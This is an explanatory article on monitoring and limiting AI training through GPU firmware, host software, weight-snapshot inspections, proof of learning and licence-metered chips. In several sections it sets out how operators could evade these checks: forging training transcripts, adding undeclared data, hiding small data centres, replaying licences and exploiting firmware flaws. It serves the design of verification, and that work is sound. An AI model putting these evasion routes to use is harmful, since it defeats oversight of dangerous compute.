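# Monitoring and limiting AI training through GPU firmware and host software

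## How GPUs, firmware and host software relate to a training run

Developers train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many arithmetic operations at once. A training run is the computation that produces one model, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Some laws take effect once a run passes a certain number of operations. Researchers have therefore proposed using the machines themselves to check that number, or to stop a run that exceeds a limit. Some proposals change a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system and usually carries the manufacturer's signature. Others rely on monitoring software on the host, which is the server that holds the GPUs and sends them work, or on separate devices attached to the chip or the server. The usual reason for starting with hardware, given in the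 UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, is that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that a government can count and restrict.

All of these proposals depend on how much a single GPU, or a program that reads its counters, can reveal about the model in training. By default, this is not much, because the GPU holds a fragment of the model and performs the same kind of arithmetic whatever its purpose. Most of the information a regulator would want is in higher-level software that the developer controls.

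### From the job scheduler to the chip

A training run starts at the job scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that divides a cluster's machines among its users. An engineer requests, say, 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and the scheduler starts the same program on all of them. The scheduler records which account submitted the job, which machines it used and how long it ran. It does not record what the job computed, and the engineer can give the job any name. Engineers restart a long run from a saved copy after hardware failures, so one run may appear as dozens of jobs in the scheduler's log.

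On each server, the program usually runs as one host process per GPU. These processes are ordinary software, often written in Python with the PyTorch library. They hold nearly all the information relevant to monitoring: the model's architecture, the number of parameters (the adjustable values, also called weights, that training sets), the training data, the number of tokens (word fragments) processed so far, and the total number of processes in the job. But the developer can rewrite any of this software, so a figure taken from it is no more reliable than the developer's own statement.

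The host process leaves the heavy arithmetic to kernels, which are small compiled programs that run on the GPU and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The driver sits between the process and the GPU. It allocates the GPU's memory, loads the kernels and sets up the queues through which work arrives, so it has a record of how much GPU memory each process uses and has access to the compiled code. On Nvidia's chips, once a queue exists, the process can write to it directly, without the part of the driver inside the operating system handling each launch. This keeps launches fast, but it also means that normal operation does not produce a complete log of what ran on the chip.

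Firmware runs on small processors within the GPU. It starts the chip, manages clock speeds, power and memory errors, and supplies readings to the driver. Host software can collect many of those readings, known as telemetry, through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML): power draw, temperature, memory in use, and utilisation. NVML's utilisation figure is the share of recent time in which at least one kernel was running, so a chip can show 100% while doing arithmetic at a small fraction of its peak rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists finer counters on the H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. These cover floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over the links to other GPUs and to the host.

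At the bottom of the stack, the kernels mostly multiply matrices. A kernel receives memory addresses and matrix dimensions, and nothing in those inputs identifies the numbers as the weights of a language model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for monitoring training through chips, acknowledges this problem. Data-centre GPUs also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether a job was training a neural network.

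### The steps of training

One step of training launches thousands of kernels. In the forward pass, the GPU passes a batch of text through the model's layers in order, multiplying it by each layer's weights, to predict each next token. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the error. Different chips usually work on different parts of the batch, so they exchange their gradients and average them. Finally, in the optimiser update, a rule called the optimiser changes each weight slightly, and the next step starts from the new values. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, involves only forward passes.

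The exchange of results matters for monitoring because it joins thousands of chips into one run. Large models do not fit on one chip. As Shavit explains, developers split the weights into shards and place a shard on each chip. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradients and the optimiser's own records, which raises the figure to 200 chips. An inspector with full access to one chip's memory would have half a percent of the model's training state. When developers split a model this way, chips must also pass intermediate results to one another during the forward and backward passes, as well as gradients at the end.

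It is hard to infer the size of a training run from the traffic at one chip. In a ring, a common arrangement for averaging gradients, each chip sends data to one neighbour and receives data from another until all of them hold the average. With N chips, each sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, which is 1.998 times for 1,000 chips and 1.9999 times for 30,000. A byte counter on the link would show practically the same total per step in both cases. Real clusters mix rings with other patterns, and the timing of traffic may give some hint of the layout, but the GPU normally receives the actual number of participants only as a value that host software supplies.

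### Counting operations

The usual measure of a run's size is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP is a total, and FLOP/s is a rate. For language models a short formula gives the total to a fair approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it calculates gradients for both the parameters and the signals that pass between layers. The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P is the number of active parameters.

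The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models include several example calculations of training compute. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A dense model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

The same guidelines also allow a provider to estimate compute from the hardware, using C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak rate of each chip, and U is the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. One chip's records could at best supply its own L, H and U, but not the number of chips in the cluster, and U is often a guess. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, for which the guidelines assume 50% utilisation and arrive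 at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the other formula, 6 × P × D, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times the largest token count among the Commission's other examples. Perhaps the chips ran well below half of their peak, or spent many of those hours on work that 6 × P × D leaves out. Either way, an estimate based on chip-hours can differ widely from the size of the run, even when the developer has published the figures and has no evident reason to hide anything.

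### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold and requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

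In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second together with networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A cluster threshold applies to what a group of connected machines could do, so an official can check it without knowing what jobs they run.

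Both thresholds for training runs depend on figures that developers report. Ansari found no independent technical way in the EU, the US or the UK to verify that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. This gap is why people are interested in tallies kept by the hardware.

### One chip's share of a large run

An H100 running at about 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s would sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 2.9 million chip-days, or about 97 days on 30,000 chips. The same chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under ten days. These estimates depend on the assumed rate. Shavit's table gives only 1.47 million H100-days for a somewhat larger run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, because he cautiously assumes that every chip works at its full peak.

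Each of the 30,000 chips performs about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP over the 97 days. It would perform the same number in the same time doing unrelated work at the same rate, whether for one customer or fifty. Even an accurate, well-protected count of a chip's operations therefore does not identify the training run.

A limit on the chip has the same weakness. One chip at this rate would need nearly 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP alone, so a per-chip cap equal to the legal threshold would never take effect. A cap of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP would take effect on every busy chip after about three months, whatever the chip had been doing. A developer with 60,000 chips would also finish the run in half the time, with half as much computation on each chip. Recognising the run requires knowing which chips worked together, which takes records from the network, the scheduler or the cloud provider. The cluster rule in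 the American order did not cover a cluster of this size either, because 30,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, less than a third of the rule's threshold.

Even if a verifier managed to add up all 30,000 tallies, the sum would differ from the legal figure, because the legal count depends on the purpose of each computation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must include the forward passes that generate private synthetic training data, even though the chip runs them as inference. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The provider may leave out model evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger parent model from which the new one learns. It may also leave out recomputation, a common way to save memory in which the chip discards intermediate results of the forward pass and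 calculates them again during the backward pass. Full recomputation adds about a third to the operations the chip performs but doesn't change the legal total. The Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30%, which is sensible for an honest provider with full records, but an outsider with only hardware counts would struggle to get that close.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

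Proposals in this field often aim to "control" or "govern" compute, terms that cover three different tasks. Monitoring, in Ansari's terms, gives someone visibility into how the chips are used. Verification lets an outside party confirm a claim about that use, ideally without access to the developer's data or model. Enforcement prevents a violation or imposes a consequence for it.

A mechanism can do one of these without the others. A monitoring agent, a background program on the host, records GPU telemetry, but it verifies nothing if the developer can edit its log. A chip that halts after a fixed number of operations enforces a limit, even if the workload is a weather forecast rather than AI training. Tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists among the options for existing machines, could provide reliable measurements and evidence that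 nobody had interfered with the devices. They could not verify anything internal to the computation, so concluding from the chips' power use that they trained a model of a given size would still be an inference.

### Attestation and control of the machine

The operator is the party that controls the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks how the operator uses them. Shavit calls them the Prover and the Verifier, and assumes that the operator would like to break the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator has an incentive to run the approved monitoring software on the day of an inspection and something else on other days. The H100 already has two security features meant to make that harder.

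With secure boot, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware each time it starts, and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Attestation lets a remote verifier check which firmware the chip has loaded. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip uses a key that traces back to the fused one to sign a statement containing that number, the chip's identity and a digest of the loaded firmware. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the random number prevents the replay of an old answer. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that Google already uses such on-chip features to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

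The verifier learns only which firmware a particular chip runs. If that firmware doesn't record the workload, the attestation contains no information about training. A manufacturer that adds logging to its firmware will have signed earlier releases without it, so Shavit wants chips to block a return to those releases and to attest well before an inspection that they have been updated. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, which holds the signing keys and writes the code. Rival states may find this the hardest condition to meet.

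How much these features achieve depends on whether the party under scrutiny is a cloud tenant or the cloud provider. A tenant rents machines and controls the software it runs on them. The provider controls the building, the network and usually the firmware, and already keeps records of chip-hours, networking layout and power draw for billing and maintenance. A tenant cannot easily falsify those records if the provider is honest. A tenant that rents a whole server may also install its own operating system and driver. It then controls any monitoring agent inside that operating system, but the provider still controls the network switches.

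An operator that owns its machines controls every layer except the manufacturer's keys. It can replace the operating system, alter what an agent reports, disconnect the cluster from the internet and, with enough skill, open the chip. CNAS warns that commercial security features do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. According to Shavit, hardware specialists generally accept that unlimited access can defeat both attestation and the signature check. He proposes physically inspecting a random sample of chips, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Tamper-evident packaging, which shows visible traces of interference, would make the attacks even harder to hide.

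## Firmware that saves snapshots of model weights for inspectors

The weights in a chip's memory can show which model it was training, which a count of its operations cannot. In Shavit's 2023 framework, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of these weights. The operator would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask which declared run produced each fingerprint. A registry would follow chips from the factory to the data centre, so that the operator could not leave some of them out of the sample. A verifier could then check more than a run's size, and Shavit wants to support rules about the training data, the share of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the finished model's score on a benchmark.

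### What the firmware records

The weights on each chip depend on the whole run, because the chips exchange gradients and intermediate results at every step. After thousands of steps, a shard (the part of the weights held on one chip) is almost entirely determined by the run's settings, its random seed (the number from which software derives its random choices) and the full sequence of training data. Shavit points out that even if each weight is rounded to a single bit, a shard has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so two different runs will practically never produce the same one. To account for a single shard, the operator therefore has to produce a training history of the entire model, whereas a FLOP count is consistent with any job of the same size.

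The firmware takes its snapshots at random moments, because an operator who knew the schedule could put fake weights in memory just beforehand. At every clock cycle, the firmware has a small probability of interrupting the chip. The chip then freezes briefly, copies its shard of the weights to the host and computes a hash of it, a short digest from which it is infeasible to recover the data. The firmware stores the hash in chip memory that no other software can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming.

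The scheme protects trade secrets by keeping the full copy of the shard in the operator's own storage. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the verifier receives a 32-byte hash regardless of the shard's size and cannot reconstruct any weights from it. Changing even one bit of the shard would produce a different hash, so the operator cannot substitute a more innocent-looking shard later.

Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. A run on 30,000 chips would then have 3,000 snapshots a day, or one every 29 seconds. Because the chips work in step, all of them may have to wait during each snapshot. The length of the pause depends on how much data the chip copies. If a chip holds 10 gigabytes of weights and copies them to the host at 64 gigabytes per second, each pause lasts about 0.16 seconds and the run loses roughly half a percent of its time. Copying all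 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory would raise the loss to about 4%. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different places. One option is to save the chip's compiled code with the snapshot, so that the verifier can later work out where the weights were. A more intrusive option is to let the chip run only code checked and signed by a server the verifier trusts. Neither solves the harder problem of distinguishing training from other work. Until someone finds a reliable way to do that, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging firmware, and his guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator opens to monitoring. This leaves a serious gap, because a few thousand exempt chips could carry out a large training run by themselves. He suggests restricting how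 operators may network exempt chips, but does not say how an inspector would later confirm that they had complied.

Estimates of how soon such firmware could be ready vary. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of logging weights on the chip as medium, estimate that it needs one to five years of work, and think it worth attempting on existing chips. Ansari places it among the mechanisms that still require research and development. The verifier would depend on attestation and on the manufacturer that signs the firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding that dependence with a device at the edge of the data centre that would hash and timestamp all traffic going in and out. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for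 that traffic.

### How many chips inspectors must visit

Remote reports from the firmware might be enough to monitor an ordinary company, but a state could tamper with the chips. Shavit therefore adds physical inspections. An inspector checks that the chip's serial number matches the one the verifier selected, reads the stored hashes, and looks for damage to the logging mechanism. Operators who do not want inspectors in their buildings could remove a server's storage and ship the rest to a neutral site for inspection.

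Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If 1% of an operator's chips hold evidence, the probability that inspectors find none of them in a random sample of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This probability is practically the same whether the operator has 30,000 chips or ten million, because it depends on the share of chips that hold evidence. A run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors need to sample more chips to have the same chance of detecting it.

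Shavit's formula calculates that share from the size of the run:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of Tm days, and p is the desired probability of catching the run. H is the run's size in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the operator owns. H / aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives the fraction of the operator's chips that this represents. The factor with the exponent is the probability that a participating chip has saved at least one snapshot. With f = 0.1 snapshots a day and a 30-day period, this probability is 95%.

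A run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, would occupy about 3,800 H100s for 30 days at their peak rate. In a stock of ten million, that is one chip in 2,600. Inspectors would need to examine about 6,300 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run. In Shavit's annual figures for the same stock, the inspection work grows quickly as runs get smaller. GPT-3 is OpenAI's 2020 language model, and PaLM is Google's from 2022. The Chinchilla rows use compute projections that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for larger versions of their own model.

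| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Inspections per year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | 58 |

A snapshot from the first H operations isn't evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. The formula therefore applies to runs that reach twice H, and a verifier who wants to enforce a legal limit exactly has to set H at half that limit. Shavit also examines whether an operator could avoid detection by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection, while using fewer chips for longer lowers it by less than 5%, because each chip is exposed to more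 rounds of inspection. Several operators could also each contribute a few chips to a joint run, so he proposes sampling chips from all operators as if they had one owner. The column for ten million chips is therefore relevant even though no single company may own that many.

Shavit thinks a worldwide scheme for runs of 10^25 FLOP would be manageable. He assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The figure of 1,000 is the weakest, since each inspector would have to check four chips every working day and search each one for tampering. Shavit wants companies to practise inspections so that the estimates improve.

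### Checking a transcript by re-running parts of it

For each hash from an inspected chip, the operator must produce a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings and random seed, the batches of data in order, and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of the model's full weights, which developers already save at intervals. Operators would have to keep transcripts even for small runs, because inspectors cannot tell from a shard alone whether it came from a large or small model.

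Repeating every training run in full would take as much computing power as all the developers used combined. Shavit instead uses proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and, for each pair, trains from the earlier one on the listed data for the stated number of steps. The segment passes if the result is within a small distance of the later checkpoint.

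The operator will not want to hand over its data and weights for this. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let it show that it trained the model as declared without revealing anything else, but such proofs are extremely slow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with only ten million parameters.

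Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The operator first gives the verifier only hashes of its transcript, and later loads the real data and weights into the cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the selected segments, compares the result with the shard from the inspected chip, and reports a pass or a fail to the verifier. The verifier can then use the cluster to check whether the training followed the rule, for example by measuring how much of the data is code for cyberattacks.

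### Forged transcripts

Proof of learning was designed for an easier opponent than the one Shavit considers. A thief who claims someone else's model lacks the original transcript and wants to spend less than the training cost. A government hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript and may be willing to pay for the computation twice to construct a false one. By 2022, researchers had already produced false proofs that passed the original method's checks.

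Some forgeries are simple to rule out. An operator could claim that a shard was the random starting point of a new run, or present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Both claims fail if every run must begin from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. Shavit also proposes that the chip log a hash of the settings and data before training begins. The operator could not then invent a dataset that leads to the snapshot, because nobody knows what the snapshot will contain when the hash is logged.

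Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) turned these ideas into tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their protocol derives the seed from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one bit of one document changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. They also found a sign of honest training that takes little compute to check. A language model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. They measure this effect by subtracting the model's error on a training example from its average error on text outside the training set. In an honest transcript, the difference is greatest at the checkpoint right after the model saw the example.

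Researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and simulated several kinds of false transcript. When they joined two separate runs, the weights jumped where the runs met, and the later model showed no trace of the earlier data. Adding artificial checkpoints to smooth the jump removed the usual pattern of memorisation, which was visible even when they tested only 1% of the data. They could also use the same sample to detect when the model had skipped some of the declared data.

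Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because a verifier cannot test for memorisation of text it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind in one case and 5% computer code in another, and re-running a segment exposed both additions. But the verifier has to choose a segment that contains added data. Large additions to a few segments cause a visible spike in how far the weights move, and re-running a random sample of segments will reveal additions made throughout the run, but a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

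The new tests use 1.3% as much compute as training the model, not counting the segments that the verifier repeats. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train the original Chinchilla. At the H100 rate from the previous section, a trusted cluster would need about 1,250 chips for a month to check one run. A government could afford that, but the facility would be bigger than the one Shavit describes, which handles "small amounts" of training and inference.

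The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data during training, so the operator cannot commit to the data in advance. Shavit noted the same problem for his precommitment. It matters more now that developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have a provably secure method even for ordinary training, and they call their tests an opening proposal.

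### Arithmetic that does not repeat exactly

Even an honest operator may get different weights when repeating a training run. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic. Added from left to right, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 equals 1, but if the chip first adds −65,504 and 1, it rounds the result back to −65,504 and the total is 0. GPU models order and round such sums differently. One short multiplication in *Hawkeye* gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. These differences accumulate over a run, and Srivastava and colleagues found that three types of GPU produced different weights from the same software, data and seed.

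A verifier therefore cannot check a checkpoint by re-running the training and comparing hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that a mismatch proves nothing, because even an honest re-run would not produce identical bits. In Shavit's scheme, a hash can confirm that the operator has supplied the shard the chip recorded, but comparing that shard with the re-run requires some tolerance. Honest operators fail if the tolerance is too small, but a generous tolerance can let forged weights pass, a weakness exploited by the attacks that defeated proof of learning.

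Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences for small models. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the discrepancies. When a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer and auditor then obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training. The size of the logs is a larger obstacle than the slowdown. GPT-2 needed at least 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run of 17 trillion tokens would generate some 600 petabytes, and a larger model would generate more. The auditor used only a tiny fraction of the entries, so a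 method of predicting which ones matter could make the logs much smaller.

*Hawkeye* places no burden on the operator. Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix units in three generations of Nvidia chips add and round, then reproduced the units' results on an ordinary processor. For example, the A100's generation adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while the H100's adds all sixteen at once. Their simulator matched the hardware bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications. To use it, an auditor only has to know which GPU the operator used. They have not yet reproduced a complete training step, because operations such as attention, a central part of language models, need further work. They also have not yet covered chips from other manufacturers or runs spread over many GPUs.

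For full-scale training, verifiers still need a tolerance for differences between the original and repeated runs. *OVIG* (2026) sets this tolerance by experiment. The company training the model commits to its checkpoints, a committee repeats randomly chosen intervals, and the company is paid only if all of them fall within the tolerance. This suits a customer who has ordered the training and can publish the entire task, including the dataset. A developer guarding a frontier model would still need something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

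### The registry, and chips outside it

If the verifier picks chips to inspect at random from a list, a training run on unlisted chips will never be sampled. Shavit proposes starting the list at the factory, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range suited to efficient AI training. An international consortium would watch key machines by video and track the silicon through cutting and packaging. Whoever last held a missing part would have to account for it. The registry would link each finished chip's identity to its owner and record any resale or loss, and inspectors would test the entries whenever they checked a serial number.

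In *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examine where such arrangements fail. They divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third problem to become intractable first as the compute needed for a violation falls. New chips come from so few suppliers that a consortium could track or even halt production, and officials can switch off a facility they know about, but neither measure works on a facility that nobody has found.

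Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research institute, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch knows less about where the chips are. It has identified buildings housing just 15% of them, although it looked only for large facilities.

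Satellites can find a big data centre by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, so intelligence agencies may well do better. The study's classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If an operator were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

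Their argument concerns thresholds that fall over time, but the difficulty already exists at today's thresholds. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. A cluster of 1,000, much too small for satellites to pick out, would reach 10^25 in about 290 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring known chips is less sensitive to the threshold, since inspectors would be present at every facility, though they accept that a lower threshold would raise costs. Shavit's sampling would require 77,200 inspections a year for a run near 10^25 FLOP and 2.43 million for one the size of GPT-3. The stock of chips has also grown, and using 20.2 million chips instead of ten million raises his estimate from 232 inspectors to about 470.

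### Older chips, small runs and copied weights

Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. Until then, the framework cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on these chips and consumer GPUs. Consumer GPUs exchange data much more slowly (64 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's RTX 4090, against 900 for the H100), which makes large-scale training on them inefficient but perhaps not impossible.

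The framework does not cover small models or the fine-tuning of existing ones, although Shavit accepts that both can cause serious harm. Policing them through hardware would mean watching what people do on their own computers, which he rejects on ethical grounds. His proposal therefore depends on the most dangerous abilities continuing to require very large training runs. If better algorithms let developers produce those abilities with less compute, verifiers would have to lower the threshold and inspect more chips.

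Even when inspections work, they may come too late to stop the model from being copied. The formula is meant to catch a run within 30 days of its end, and by then the operator may have copied the weights to places no inspector will look. Anyone with a copy can use it on consumer GPUs, since inference needs far less communication between chips than training does. A verifier can set H well below the legal limit and sample continuously to try to find the run while it is still in progress. But unlike a chip that needs a licence, the snapshot firmware cannot halt training, so someone would still have to get the operator to stop.

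## Chips that need a licence and count their own computation

Under offline licensing, a chip computes only if it has a signed licence from a regulator. It counts its own computation against the licence's allowance and stops when the allowance runs out. The regulator needs no connection to the chip, because it can end the chip's use by not issuing another licence.

Two reports from American think tanks set out the idea in January 2024: CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. Both focused mainly on export controls, which officials struggle to enforce once a chip has left the country. Three months later, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described the simplest version he could work out, which a manufacturer might deliver to existing chips as a firmware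 update.

### From the request to the shutdown

In Petrie's design, the regulator signs licences with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The public key can only verify signatures, so an owner who extracts it from the firmware still cannot forge licences. Secure boot stops the owner from substituting a different key.

To get licences, the owner sends its chips' identity numbers to the regulator through a web portal or by email. If the regulator approves, it returns a small signed file for each chip, containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance. Only the identity numbers and these files have to be exchanged, so the scheme also works in a data centre with no internet connection.

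When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a licence in memory that survives a loss of power. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity number and whether the allowance is plausible (for example, not negative). The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Ideally the chip would store several licences, so that an approved owner never notices the change. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing.

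RAND's version slows the chip instead of stopping it. According to Ansari, performance falls to 1% when the licence expires. The RAND report compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features by licence. For a large training run, slowing the chip this much has almost the same effect as stopping it, since a run that takes 97 days at full speed would take more than 26 years at 1%.

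### Old licences and old firmware

If a chip accepted the same licence more than once, its owner could keep reusing it and never need another. The record of used licences must therefore be stored where the owner cannot rewrite it. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable, because the owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards. Signing the record would not help, because the old copy would also have a genuine signature. Petrie prefers eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow once and never restore, so a counter built from them can only go up.

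A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses, and Petrie could not establish how many the H100 has. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip has 100 to spare, a licence must last at least 18 days on average for the chip to work for five years. In his design, the chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it is powered off, so every restart uses another fuse. Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but they would let the owner keep computing for longer after the regulator decided to stop it.

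A chip without suitable memory could instead block replays as attestation does, by putting a fresh random number in each request and accepting only a licence signed for that number. But the owner would then have to contact the regulator every time the chip restarts.

As in Shavit's scheme, the chip must also refuse older signed firmware. Rollback protection does this with another counter that only goes up, which stores the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. The factory can set this counter on new chips, but owners of older chips have to raise it themselves, so Petrie wants the regulator to ask for attestation that they have. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists both signature checks and rollback protection. From this, Petrie infers that the chip already has the kind of secure memory the scheme needs.

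These protections do not help if the approved firmware contains a flaw. Rohlf (2024), who examined the RAND and CNAS proposals from a security engineer's point of view, expects a hostile state to extract the firmware and search it for flaws. Extracting a different secret from every chip would take more work as the number of chips grew, but a firmware flaw would give the attacker one easy method that works on all of them. Rohlf also thinks it would be hard to repair chips already in an adversary's hands.

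CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives a partial solution to firmware flaws. The regulator can withhold a chip's next licence until the owner installs an update that fixes the flaw. This works if the regulator learns of the flaw before the owner has used it. An owner who is already using the flaw to run chips without licences has no reason to install the update.

### An allowance of 10^21 operations

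Suppose a licence allows a chip to perform 10^21 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the rate assumed earlier for a busy H100, the licence would last 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The chip would need 63 such licences over five years. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 100,000 licences, or between three and four per chip if it ran on 30,000 chips.

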